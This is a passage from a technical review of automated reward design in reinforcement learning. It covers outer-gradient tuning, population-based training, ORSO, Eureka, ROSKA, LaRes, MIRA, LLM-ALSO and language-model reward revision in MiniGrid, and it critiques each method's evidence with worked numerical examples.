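Hu and colleagues kept the extra computation manageable by reordering the multiplication in step 2. Multiplying directly takes work proportional to n × m for every sample, where n and m are the numbers of policy and reward parameters. The reordered version takes work proportional to n + m. With 10,000 parameters in each network, that is 20,000 operations instead of 100 million, up to a constant.

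The one-update shortcut is an approximation because it ignores the reward's effect on later updates. Hu and colleagues' third version carries the influence of earlier updates forward but requires more computation. More recent work returns to the full two-level problem. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward shaping among its applications and avoids computing second derivatives. It also notes that the outer problem is well defined only if the shaped reward has a single best policy, or if all its best policies earn the same task return. If a shaped reward in the grid ranks waiting at the wall equal to reaching the goal, no single task return corresponds to that reward.

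*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) spreads a language model's reward over the individual tokens of an answer, using a weighted mixture of token-level scores. An outer search picks the weights using a statistical model of the results of earlier choices, so it needs no outer gradient. Because every trial requires some policy training, this method suits a handful of weights but would work poorly for thousands.

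### Populations that evolve their rewards

Population-based training also avoids the outer gradient. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes the basic method, in which several learners train in parallel with different settings. From time to time, a weak learner copies the network and settings of a stronger one, randomly changes some of the settings and continues training. The settings can include reward weights.

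The best-known case is a team of agents that plays Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) described the method, and the journal *Science* published it the following year (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, *Capture the Flag*, 2019). Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each player takes 4,500 actions per game, so a reward for winning is extremely sparse, and a baseline agent trained on that reward alone learned nothing.

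The game also registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate score. Each agent has its own reward for each event. The inner objective is the discounted sum of those rewards, and the outer objective is the probability of winning.

1. Thirty agents started with different event rewards. The designers fixed the signs, and the sizes were random, between 0.1 and 10.
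2. The agents played with and against others of similar skill, and each learned from its own event rewards.
3. Periodically, the system compared an agent with another from the population, using win probabilities estimated from their training games. If the gap was large enough, the loser copied the winner's network, event rewards and other settings.
4. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down.
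5. The agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

The threshold in step 3 is a little unclear. As written, the losing agent copies if an agent's estimated win probability is below 70%, which would include evenly matched pairs. The intended rule may be that the stronger agent must win at least 70% of the time.

This is a slow way to search for rewards. If the 5% applies to each event reward separately, about half of all copies leave all 13 unchanged. Going from 0.1 to 10 would take 26 successive increases, and an agent could be revised at most about 450 times in its 450,000 games. Selection among the random starting values probably mattered at least as much as mutation. A 20% change also never flips a sign, so this method, unlike Hu and colleagues', could not have corrected a term to which the designers had given the wrong sign.

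Two of the agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two human players. A baseline trained with hand-set event rewards, taken from the game's own points system, stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players. But the baseline also lacked the population, the automatic tuning of other settings and the more elaborate network, so the difference does not show how much the evolved rewards contributed.

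Running 30 learners at once takes a lot of compute, and random mutation wastes some of it. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) keeps the copying but records how earlier settings performed and uses a bandit algorithm to choose new ones. A bandit algorithm divides trials among options whose values are unknown.

### ORSO: dividing training time among candidate rewards

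Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) developed ORSO, short for online reward selection and policy optimisation, which applies the bandit idea to whole reward functions. They were trying to improve on the obvious approach of training a policy to completion under every candidate reward and keeping the best, which gives hopeless candidates as much training as good ones.

1. Generate K candidate rewards. In the experiments a language model, GPT-4, wrote them, but randomly drawn weights on preset terms would also do. Discard any that crash or return infinite or undefined values when a random policy runs under them.
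2. Start a separate policy for each candidate.
3. Pick a candidate and train its policy for a short turn, one hundredth of a normal training run.
4. Measure that policy on the task reward, update the candidate's statistics and go back to step 3.
5. Replace the whole set once one candidate has had a full training run, or once all of them have fallen too far behind the best earlier policy. Half of the new candidates are variations on the best one so far and half are new. All policies start again from scratch.

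Each learner in ORSO therefore keeps the same reward function throughout its training. ORSO changes only how it divides training time among the learners, until step 5 replaces both the learners and their reward functions.

The measure of waste is regret. If J(π\*) is the task return of the best possible policy and πₜ is the policy trained in turn t, the regret over T turns is

Reg(T) = Σₜ [J(π\*) − J(πₜ)].

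Nobody knows J(π\*) in practice, so in the experiments Zhang and colleagues compared the best policy so far with one trained on a human-designed reward. If the policy trained on the human reward scores 10 and ORSO's best policy scores 8, the normalised regret is 0.2. If ORSO's best policy scores 11, the regret is −0.1.

The selection rule that worked best, D³RB, keeps a coefficient d for each candidate, which estimates how quickly that candidate accumulates regret. The next turn goes to the candidate with the lowest potential, d√n, where n is the number of turns it has had. After each turn, D³RB compares the candidate's average score with the best average in the set, leaving a margin for noise, to test whether the candidate is doing worse than its coefficient allows. If the candidate fails, its coefficient doubles. For example, two candidates with coefficients of 1 and four turns each both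 have a potential of 2. If one fails the test, its potential rises to 4, and the other gets the next 12 turns as long as it keeps passing.

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks: balancing a pole, balancing a ball, making a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot run, and turning objects with two robot hands. They used budgets of 5, 10 and 15 full training runs and sets of 4, 8 and 16 candidates. At the largest budget, ORSO achieved a task reward 56% higher than training every candidate to completion did. With budgets of 10 runs or more, it also beat the human-designed rewards on average. They estimated that ORSO reached human-level performance on one GPU about as fast as training every candidate to completion did on up to eight.

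A harder test used 96 candidates for the four-legged robot and a budget of 15 runs, too small to train them all. Zhang and colleagues separately trained a policy to completion under each candidate to see which were good. The scores ranged from 0 to 10.24, and a dozen were below 0.25. D³RB consistently picked candidates near the top. Greedier rules depended more on luck, and rules that explored more ran short of training time.

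The theory is weaker than the experiments. The sharpest regret bound assumes that one candidate reward outperforms all the others whenever they have had the same number of turns. This rules out a reward that starts slowly and later overtakes a rival that has levelled off, the case Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the danger of committing too early.

ORSO also depends entirely on the task reward it uses to select among reward functions. The reward it chose for the humanoid had a single term, exp(speed/0.1) − 1, where speed is measured towards the target. If speed is in metres per second, a robot moving at 0.5 receives about 147 per step and one moving at 1.0 receives about 22,000. The human-designed reward also rewards an upright posture and penalises effort, but the task reward measures only progress towards the target, so ORSO did not select for either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge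 that qualities such as a pleasant gait are hard to write into a task reward.

### Constant adjustment and responses to a stall

These methods adjust rewards on a schedule, whenever performance is on one side of a threshold, or after every batch of data. None of them tests whether the task criterion has stopped improving. The table shows what each would do if that criterion plateaued.

| Method | What it monitors | What it needs | What happens on a plateau |
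|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Step count | Preset terms and a timetable | Weights keep moving as planned |
| Threshold rule | Accuracy, success or episode length | Preset terms and hand-set marks | Weights move only if the flat level is past a mark |
| Outer gradient | Task return in recent episodes | Varying task returns and extra computation per update | Weights move if the task and shaping gradients conflict, but not if both are zero |
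| Population | Performance relative to other learners | Many learners at once | Weak learners can go on copying and mutating |
| ORSO | Task reward under each candidate | A stock of candidates and a budget of several runs | Training time shifts to other candidates, and eventually a new set replaces them |

Under OmniH2O's rule, a robot stuck at an average of 80 steps per episode would keep the same penalties indefinitely, because 80 falls between the rule's two thresholds. ORSO comes closest to responding to a stall, since it replaces its candidates when all of them do much worse than an earlier policy, but it also replaces them on a schedule.

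A supervisor could run any of these revisers only when a plateau test detects stagnation, so that the reward stays fixed while learning is going well. This might reduce instability, since frequent weight changes can themselves be harmful. But the outer gradient can correct a bad weight long before a window test would detect a problem, and waiting for a plateau would lose that advantage.

Tuning a reward function's weights cannot supply a missing term. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested how much tuning alone could improve performance in a racing game. It tuned the weights of poorly performing reward functions until their output correlated almost perfectly with that of a good reward, then retrained the agents. Tuning improved performance in one case but was not enough in another, despite the near-perfect correlation.

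## Language models that rewrite the reward

Given a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, a language model can write a program that computes the reward, including terms that no designer thought to list. Early systems searched for a good reward between runs, training a new policy for each candidate. Later systems keep the trained policy, and a few revise its reward partway through training.

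### Eureka: sixteen rewards at a time

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the code that defines what the robot observes, but no existing reward code.

1. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions independently. Each had to return its terms separately as well as their total.
2. PPO trained a new policy from scratch under each one.
3. A separate task metric, such as forward progress or whether a door opened, scored the policies, and the reward behind the best one won the round.
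4. The system recorded each term of the winning reward at checkpoints throughout training and wrote the values out as text.
5. GPT-4 received the winning reward with these statistics and wrote 16 new versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. Each search lasted five rounds, with 16 candidate reward programs per round, so each task required training up to 400 policies. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight GPUs. Writing several candidates at once protects against bugs, because if each program independently had a 50% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000.

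The prompt that accompanied the statistics told GPT-4 how to read them:

- If the success rate is always near zero, rewrite the entire reward function.
- If a term's values hardly change during training, rescale it, rewrite it or discard it.
- If a term is much larger than the others, rescale it.

The first instruction is a rough test for stagnation, but it has no numerical threshold, so the result depends on how GPT-4 interprets "near zero". The test is also applied only after training has finished, and the next round starts with new policies, so it can't help the policy that got stuck.

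The first instruction applied in a task where two robot hands had to bring the spout of a kettle to a bucket. The search began with a reward written by the task's designers. In the training run given to GPT-4, success was 0.00 at all ten checkpoints. After one round of revision, the listed success rate rose from 11% for the designers' reward to 91%.

### Reading the statistics

The second instruction came up when a simulated humanoid was learning to run. Its reward had a speed term, exp(speed), and a posture term, exp(torso height). GPT-4 received ten checkpoints, five of which are shown here:

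| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed term | 1.05 | 6.33 | 66.72 | 148.37 | 204.21 |
| Posture term | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.28 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 1.18 | 2.95 | 3.52 | 3.67 |

The task score had almost stopped rising by the end, but GPT-4's explanation did not mention this and was mostly about the flat posture term. The new reward used exp(speed/5) and exp(height/10) and added a penalty for energy use.

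Dividing the height by 10 made the posture term flatter. When the torso drops by 0.1, the old term falls by about 0.31 and the new one by about 0.01. But the speed term shrank far more, from about 204 to about 3. At the end of the old run, an extra unit of speed added roughly 60 times as much reward as an extra unit of height, and under the new reward it would add about 5 times as much. The best task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The better balance may explain the rise, but so may the energy penalty, or luck, because each candidate was trained only once.

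In another example, a robot hand was learning to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. When the angular speed ω is above 5, the penalty is exp(−10(ω − 5)), which is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at a speed of 6. The penalty shrinks as the object spins faster, which is nearly the opposite of what GPT-4 described. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka can tolerate mistakes like this because it chooses rewards by training policies on them, a protection that would be missing if a supervisor accepted revisions because the explanation sounded right.

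### How good the rewards were

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other). Ma and colleagues limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 so that a few enormous gains would not dominate the average.

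Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human ones using PPO settings that suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could try hundreds of rewards and keep the one that did best on the metric used for the comparison. The human designers presumably went through some trial and error too, but probably not 400 full training runs per task.

Two other experiments give more evidence on whether revision itself helps. Two rounds of 16 rewards did better than a single round of 32, so revising the best attempt was more useful than making more first attempts. When GPT-4 saw only the task score, without the statistics for each term, the average normalised score on the first group of tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger on tasks with more complicated robots.

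Later systems kept this basic search but tried to make it more efficient. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, in which a Coder writes and checks the reward program and an Evaluator supplies feedback. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, CARD also keeps trajectories from earlier rounds and checks whether a new reward ranks the successful ones above the failures.

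This check can rule out some bad rewards without any training. Suppose a candidate reward for the grid gives 1 at the goal and 0.05 for every step spent within two squares of it, even on the wrong side of the wall. A stored episode in which the learner stood at the wall for 100 steps would receive 5, while a quick success would receive little more than 1. The failure scores higher than the success, so the candidate can be rejected. But the check needs at least one success for comparison, so it cannot be used if the learner has never reached the goal.

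*R²E* (2026) argues that sampling a language model repeatedly in the same role explores possible reward functions poorly, so it assigns different roles to parallel calls.

### Refitting the reward while the policy trains

Researchers began using language models to revise rewards within a training run at about the same time as Eureka. In *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, Zeng and Xu (2023) had a model write the structure of a reward once, then fitted the numbers in it during training. For the structure, the model described the skill in words, chose the relevant sensor readings, listed what the robot should and should not do, and turned all of this into Python. Zeng and Xu did not trust the model to get the numbers right because physical skills are sensitive to exact values and the model's numerical reasoning was weak.

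They therefore asked it only to compare episodes. The procedure, which they call self-alignment, repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on the current reward.
2. Collect episodes from the latest policy and from the replay buffer.
3. Rank them twice, once with the language model, which judges how each episode ended, and once with the reward function.
4. Take every pair on which the rankings disagree and an equal number on which they agree. The second group helps preserve what the reward already gets right.
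5. Adjust the reward's parameters to fit the language model's preferences better, then go on training the same policy.

Step 5 uses a standard formula for preferences. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of two episodes, the predicted probability that the language model prefers episode i is

P(i ≻ j) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)),

where β sets how consistent the model's choices should be. Suppose β is 1 and the current reward gives the two episodes 2 and 3. The predicted probability that the model prefers the first is then 0.27. If the model does prefer it, the procedure looks for parameters that raise this probability. Parameters that reversed the two totals would raise it to 0.73.

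Zeng and Xu also recomputed the outdated rewards in the replay buffer with the new parameters, which let the learner reuse its past experience. This is possible only if the buffer stores all the inputs to the reward function.

When the two rankings agree but the language model finds no successful episode, the procedure has no disagreements to learn from. It then prompts the model to identify what is blocking success and which reward or penalty term is involved, and strengthens that term. This is an early example of a trigger for revising the reward, although it depends on the absence of success, not on a flat training curve.

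Zeng and Xu tested the method in simulation on touching an object, grasping and lifting it, and pushing it to a target. The fitted rewards led to good behaviour in significantly fewer training steps than the baselines. The method's main weakness is that every judgement comes from the same language model. It assumes that the model's rankings match those of a person who knows the goal, and if the model consistently misjudges some kind of episode, the fitted reward will contain the same error.

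### ROSKA: how much of the old policy to keep

Eureka's search discards every trained policy. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, presented ROSKA, which instead passes the best policy on to the next round. They noted that a plain warm start can go wrong because the old policy may adapt slowly or not at all if the new reward is very different, and a fully converged network can take longer to improve than a fresh one.

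ROSKA therefore mixes the old parameters with random ones:

θ(α) = αθ_old + (1 − α)θ_random.

An α of 1 gives an ordinary warm start, and an α of 0 starts training from scratch. If a parameter is 0.8 in the old network and 0.1 in the randomly initialized one, an α of 0.7 sets it to 0.59.

The best α depends on the new reward, so ROSKA searches for it separately for each candidate using Bayesian optimisation:

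1. Try a few values of α, train each mixed policy briefly and measure its performance on the task.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts performance from α, with an estimate of its own uncertainty.
3. Try the value with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, and update the model.
4. After a small number of trials, train fully from the best α.

Short trials make this practical. Huang and colleagues justify them by observing that mixed policies usually separate after a few updates. That may hold for robot control, but not for a learner that improves suddenly late in training, as the puzzle-solving model did.

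ROSKA also adjusts when the search for a better reward stalls. Eureka generates the same number of reward functions every round, and sometimes none of them improves on the previous best. ROSKA keeps generating batches until one does, then moves to the next round. Difficult rounds get more candidates without necessarily raising the total, because easy rounds end sooner. But this method doesn't establish whether the reward is what is holding training back.

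Huang and colleagues report an average normalised improvement of 95.3% across several complex robot tasks, with 89% of the data. An 11% reduction in data is modest for a method that does not start from scratch, probably because testing values of α uses some of the data that the warm starts save. The improvement is hard to attribute to better rewards alone, because ROSKA's final policy has inherited training from several earlier rounds, whereas each Eureka policy is trained for only one. A reward that works well for an already trained policy may not work for training a new one from scratch.

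### LaRes: shared experience for a population

*LaRes* (NeurIPS 2025) trains several policies at once under different rewards. Periodically, a language model rewrites the weaker rewards using the best one as a guide, and their agents restart from the best agent. This resembles the Capture the Flag population, except that the language model can change the reward formula, while random mutation could only change the size of the numbers in it.

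In LaRes, all the agents share one buffer, which stores each transition with a reward from every reward function in the population. In the grid, picking up the key might be worth 0.1 under the first function, 0.5 under the second and 0 under the third. When the language model rewrites the third function, LaRes recomputes that function's reward for every stored transition. The agent using the new function can then learn from the whole population's past experience, including transitions collected before that function existed.

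Restarting from the best agent lets training under the new reward begin with a capable policy, but the change in reward can ruin that policy. If the old reward gave about 1 per step and the new one gives 100, the same behaviour produces much larger learning signals. LaRes rescales the rewards and limits how far the parameters can move, to prevent "policy collapse". Because of the rescaling, a higher training reward after a revision is not evidence of progress, so the system has to judge rewards by how the policies perform. LaRes achieved better final performance than strong baselines and needed less experience, with or without initial reward functions.

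### MIRA: calling the model when training looks wrong

None of these systems keeps the reward fixed until a monitor detects a problem. *MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) comes closer, using an inner and an outer loop. A language model first writes a set of reward factors that a program can compute. The inner loop then trains the policy together with a network that combines these factors into a training reward, and it fits that network to the sparse outcomes of the real task. The outer loop monitors diagnostic measurements of learning and calls the language model only when they show a pathological pattern. The model then makes targeted changes to the structure of the reward.

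This design separates two repairs that Eureka handles with the same prompt. The inner loop can continuously correct the balance between factors without calling the language model, but if a necessary factor is missing, the outer loop has to add it. Suppose the factors in the grid are closeness to the goal and the number of steps taken. However the network combines them, the reward won't encourage the learner to go back for the key. A structural edit could add a factor for holding the key.

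The outer loop also matters when every episode fails, because the inner loop, like the gradient methods, then has little to learn from. Diagnostics can still show that something is wrong. Zhang, Xu and Sun name both reward hacking and stalled exploration as problems that earlier automated methods can cause.

On the MuJoCo benchmarks, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, MIRA corrected flawed initial rewards and reached better final performance than strong reward-design baselines, with less experience. These results support the complete system but do not isolate the value of waiting for a diagnostic before calling the language model. The most direct test would keep the inner loop and call the language model the same number of times, but at fixed times.

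A trigger of this kind must also distinguish real problems from ordinary learning. A false alarm in MIRA can do more damage than one in Eureka, because it changes the reward of a policy that is still training. Diagnostics can also show a symptom without identifying the fault behind it, so *When LLM Reward Design Fails* pairs them with a list of named failure types.

### LLM-ALSO: branches and a validation gate

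*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses a validation gate to test reward revisions for teams of agents in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents find food and often have to collect it together. One language model, the Critic, reads performance measurements and summaries of behaviour, such as how much of the map the agents cover and how often they fail to collect food, and writes a diagnosis. A second model, the Generator, uses the diagnosis to propose changes to the reward.

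The Generator cannot write arbitrary code. It chooses weights for six prewritten components, which score progress in collecting food, movement towards food, exploration, the division of agents among targets, readiness to collect together, and stability late in training. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If Φ is the weighted score of a state, the shaping term is

F = β(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)),

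where β sets its strength. With β at 1 and γ at 0.99, a move that raises Φ from 0.40 to 0.50 earns 0.095. This restriction rules out broken programs and many strange incentives, but it also gives up much of what a language model can add. If the team needs a term that is not among the six, the Generator cannot supply it.

In most experiments the main run lasted 2.05 million steps, and the procedure was as follows:

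1. Train once on the task reward alone, so that the Critic has something to diagnose.
2. Try six shaping configurations, in two rounds of three, and continue from the best one at about 800,000 steps.
3. Pause at 1 million steps and make copies of the learners. One copy continues with the current reward, as a no-change control. Three others continue with proposed rewards.
4. After 300,000 steps, show the results to the language models and test three more proposals from the same starting point.
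5. Let a fixed rule choose the winner. The main run continues from the end of the winning branch, with that branch's reward.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 at 1.5 million steps.

To show that a revised reward helps, the branch trained on it has to do better than a control copy of the same checkpoint that had the same extra training under the old reward. Doing better than the checkpoint itself is weak evidence, because learners usually improve during another 300,000 steps whatever the supervisor does.

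The gate's rule in step 5 scores every branch on the original task reward:

S = 0.35·LastK + 0.35·AUC + 0.20·Final + 0.10·Best − 0.10·(SpikeGap + StdLastK).

LastK is the mean of the last few evaluations, AUC summarises performance over the whole branch, and Final and Best are the last and highest evaluations. StdLastK is the standard deviation of the last few, and SpikeGap is Best minus LastK. The formula looks as though it rewards a high peak and then penalises an isolated one. In fact the two uses of Best cancel exactly, and it simplifies to

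S = 0.45·LastK + 0.35·AUC + 0.20·Final − 0.10·StdLastK.

A brief peak therefore matters only insofar as it changes the averages and the standard deviation. This is sensible for a gate because a single lucky evaluation should not decide which reward the team trains on.

Wu and colleagues report scores from one run on a 10 × 10 grid. At the first checkpoint, the control scored 0.216 and the first three proposals scored 0.275, 0.383 and 0.254. The gate adopted the second, which beat the control by 0.167. At the second checkpoint, the control scored 0.765 and the best of six proposals scored 0.767, which the gate rejected as a near tie. The other five did worse than the control, three of them by more than 0.13. A system that accepted the language model's first proposal, which scored 0.627, would have made the team perform worse.

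Rejecting near ties makes it less likely that the reward is changed by accident. If six revisions were all exactly as good as the old reward and the seven branches differed only by noise, one of the revisions would still come first six times out of seven. The right margin depends on how much two identical branches differ, and a second control branch would give at least a rough estimate of that.

### Foraging results and the price of the branches

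Wu and colleagues tested five versions of the game with two learning algorithms, QMIX and MAPPO. QMIX learns the value of the team's joint actions, and MAPPO is a multi-agent version of PPO. The table gives the average task return during training for five of the ten combinations. "One-model shaping" means a single language model chose a configuration at the start, which then stayed fixed.

| Task and algorithm | Task reward only | Fixed shaping | One-model shaping | LLM-ALSO |
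|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 1 food, QMIX | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 8 × 8, 2 agents, 2 food, MAPPO | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 10 × 10, 2 agents, 1 food, QMIX | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 15 × 15, 3 agents, 4 food, MAPPO | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 15 × 15, 3 agents, 4 food, QMIX | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

LLM-ALSO had the highest average in nine of the ten combinations, though several of the differences were small. On the largest grid with MAPPO, its best return was 0.98, against 0.75 for the task reward alone. With QMIX on the same grid, where improvement was most needed, two rounds of diagnosis and testing barely helped, and the best return was only 0.10. MAPPO's success there suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered more than the reward, although MAPPO also trained for nearly five times as long.

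The averages somewhat favor LLM-ALSO because they include only the winning branches, while the baselines' averages include everything that happened in their one final run. Choosing the best of seven branches would raise the average a little even if all seven had the same reward. A useful extra baseline would run seven unchanged copies at each checkpoint and continue from the best.

Some evidence suggests that selection was not the main cause, at least on the 10 × 10 grid with QMIX. Wu and colleagues tested a version that kept the branches and the gate but replaced the Critic and Generator with a single language model. It averaged 0.26, barely above the 0.25 of one-model shaping and well short of LLM-ALSO's 0.32, so the branches alone did not produce the higher average. They may still have improved the best return, which rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in the single-model version, close to LLM-ALSO's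 0.95.

All this testing takes many extra training steps. Fourteen branches of 300,000 steps come to 4.2 million, twice the length of the main run. The diagnostic run adds 2.05 million steps and the six initial trials add 5.1 million. After subtracting the parts that become the main run, the total is about 12 million steps, nearly six times what training on the task reward alone requires. The tables compare final runs of equal length, so they do not show what the baselines could have achieved with the same total. On the small grids, where every method eventually reached a near-perfect score with MAPPO, the extra steps brought very little benefit. They are more worthwhile where ordinary training levels off at a low score, or where a simulator takes little compute to run and a bad revision would do a lot of harm.

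LLM-ALSO runs its branches at scheduled checkpoints, whether or not learning has plateaued. In the longer experiments, which lasted 10 million steps, the checkpoints came at 1.5 and 2.5 million, so the supervisor would not have reacted to a stall at 5 million. Diagnostics like MIRA's could start the branches instead, which would avoid running them in a healthy run and keep the supervisor available until the end. But as with the gradient methods, waiting for a plateau can delay or miss a useful revision, because comparing branches with the no-change control can reveal one even when there is no sign of a stall.

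## Whether diagnosing the failure improves the revision

MIRA and LLM-ALSO both diagnose a run before revising its reward. Both assume that a supervisor that knows why training failed writes a better reward than one that merely tries again, but researchers seldom test this assumption on its own. A fair test would give both supervisors the same number of attempts and the same amount of training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* comes closest to such a test. Its results support the weaker claim that telling a language model about common mistakes helps a good deal, but they show no clear extra benefit so far from telling it which mistake it has just made.

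### Short trials and three warnings

Youting Wang and colleagues worked mainly with MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds much like the key-and-door example. Their procedure revises rewards between runs:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, receives a description of the task and writes a reward function. The function can use the learner's position, what it is carrying and short texts about events, such as a door opening.
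2. PPO trains a policy under that reward for a trial of 500 episodes.
3. If the success rate is below 95%, Haiku receives its old code, the success rate, the mean reward and any warnings, and writes a new version.
4. After at most three rewrites, PPO trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes under the latest version.

Three rules produce the warnings:

- **Reward hacking:** the mean reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%.
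- **Weak shaping:** the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%.
- **Plateau:** after more than 1,000 episodes, the success rate is between 10% and 70% and has risen by less than five percentage points.

The plateau rule could not fire in a 500-episode trial. Every trial below 95% leads to a revision with or without a warning, and a warning only adds text to the prompt. The experiments can therefore show whether describing the failure helps the language model, but they do not test stagnation as a trigger for revision.

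### One reward function in four versions

The worked example in the paper comes from DoorKey-8×8, where the learner has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

| Version | Main features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 for the key, 0.25 for the door, 0.01 for each step holding the key | 29% in the trial |
| Second | No bonus for holding the key; a bonus for getting further right than before | 67% in the trial |
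| Third | Key and door bonuses raised to 0.5; more exploration bonuses | 78% in the trial |
| Fourth | No exploration bonuses; 0.3 for the door; a penalty after 60 steps without moving | 99% after full training |

The first version of the reward function has an obvious fault, since a learner that holds the key for 25 steps gets as much reward as one that opens the door. Haiku removed the bonus for holding the key in its first rewrite, and the success rate more than doubled.

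None of the three warnings applies at success rates of 29%, 67% and 78%. If the rules used the success rates in the table, Haiku made all three repairs without a warning, even though this looks like a successful diagnosis. It did have the numbers, and every rewrite prompt included a fixed list of common mistakes, starting with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

The fourth version never had a trial. It reached 99% after 3,000 episodes, while the third version reached 78% after 500, so the last rewrite may not have improved anything. The procedure doesn't validate a rewrite before adopting it, so an untested rewrite can replace a version that was already working well.

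### Where revision helped and where it failed

Wang and colleagues measured success over the last 100 training episodes and averaged it over ten seeds, each with its own reward function:

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Revised | Designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
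| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Extra training does not explain the largest gains. With 4,500 episodes, the most that the revision procedure can use, learners without shaping reached a 4.7% success rate on DoorKey-8×8, and those with first-attempt rewards reached 57.9%. But on KeyCorridor, longer training raised the success rate of learners with first-attempt rewards from 31.2% to 54.8%, so the gain from revision shrinks from about 55 points to about 32 when both methods have the same episode limit.

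On LavaGap and FourRooms, learners did best without shaping. For LavaGap, the paper gives a success rate of 88.8% with the revised rewards under a faulty count, and 54.4% under the corrected count used in the table. The rate without shaping is 64.4% under both counts, so some of the added reward was probably miscounted as success. A supervisor using the faulty count would have kept a reward that made the learner worse.

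The warnings did harm on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while returns on HalfCheetah were around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning fired after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing useful reward terms.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the success-based rules with one that warned of stagnation if the mean return differed by less than 5% between the two halves of a trial. This was the only stagnation warning in the study that could be triggered, and it brought no reliable improvement. On Hopper, the revised rewards gave a return of 472, against 485 for a single attempt. The default reward reached 882 with 1,600 episodes of training, so Hopper mostly needed longer training.

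### Warnings compared with a fixed list

To find out what made the rewrites better, Wang and colleagues removed information from the prompt:

| What Haiku received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and mean reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The numbers, the list and any warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

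Revising the reward function using only the numbers helped somewhat on DoorKey-8×8, but on KeyCorridor the agents did no better than without reward shaping. Adding the fixed list closed most of the gap between the numbers alone and the full procedure, particularly on KeyCorridor.

The remaining gap between the list and the full procedure is too uncertain to credit to the warnings. On DoorKey-8×8 the gap is 10.0 points, and 9.9 of those come from one seed, which reached 1% with the list alone and 100% with the full procedure. A warning may have prevented that failure, or the list-only run may have failed by chance.

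The list had three items: avoid per-step bonuses, remember that action 0 means "turn left" and action 2 means "forward", and note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. The second item was important, though it is documentation that the original prompt arguably should have contained. When Wang and colleagues labelled 49 of the reward functions that had been revised, 23 gave too much continuous reward, 17 misused the environment's actions or data, and only one was mainly too weak. Misuse was the main fault in the grid worlds, but none of the three warnings can identify it.

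Other program-writing systems are similarly sensitive to their prompts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran one on a circle-packing problem. It found the best known result of an earlier run in all three attempts when the prompt contained expert hints, and in one of three when the hints were minimal.

### Removing one warning at a time

Wang and colleagues also reran the procedure on three seeds with one warning rule removed:

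| Task | All rules | No reward-hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No plateau rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |

They suggest that the reward-hacking rule raised false alarms on KeyCorridor and caused harmful rewrites. This is plausible because a learner that reliably collects the key and door bonuses can have a mean reward above 0.5 before it learns to reach the goal, and the rule would flag this progress as hacking.

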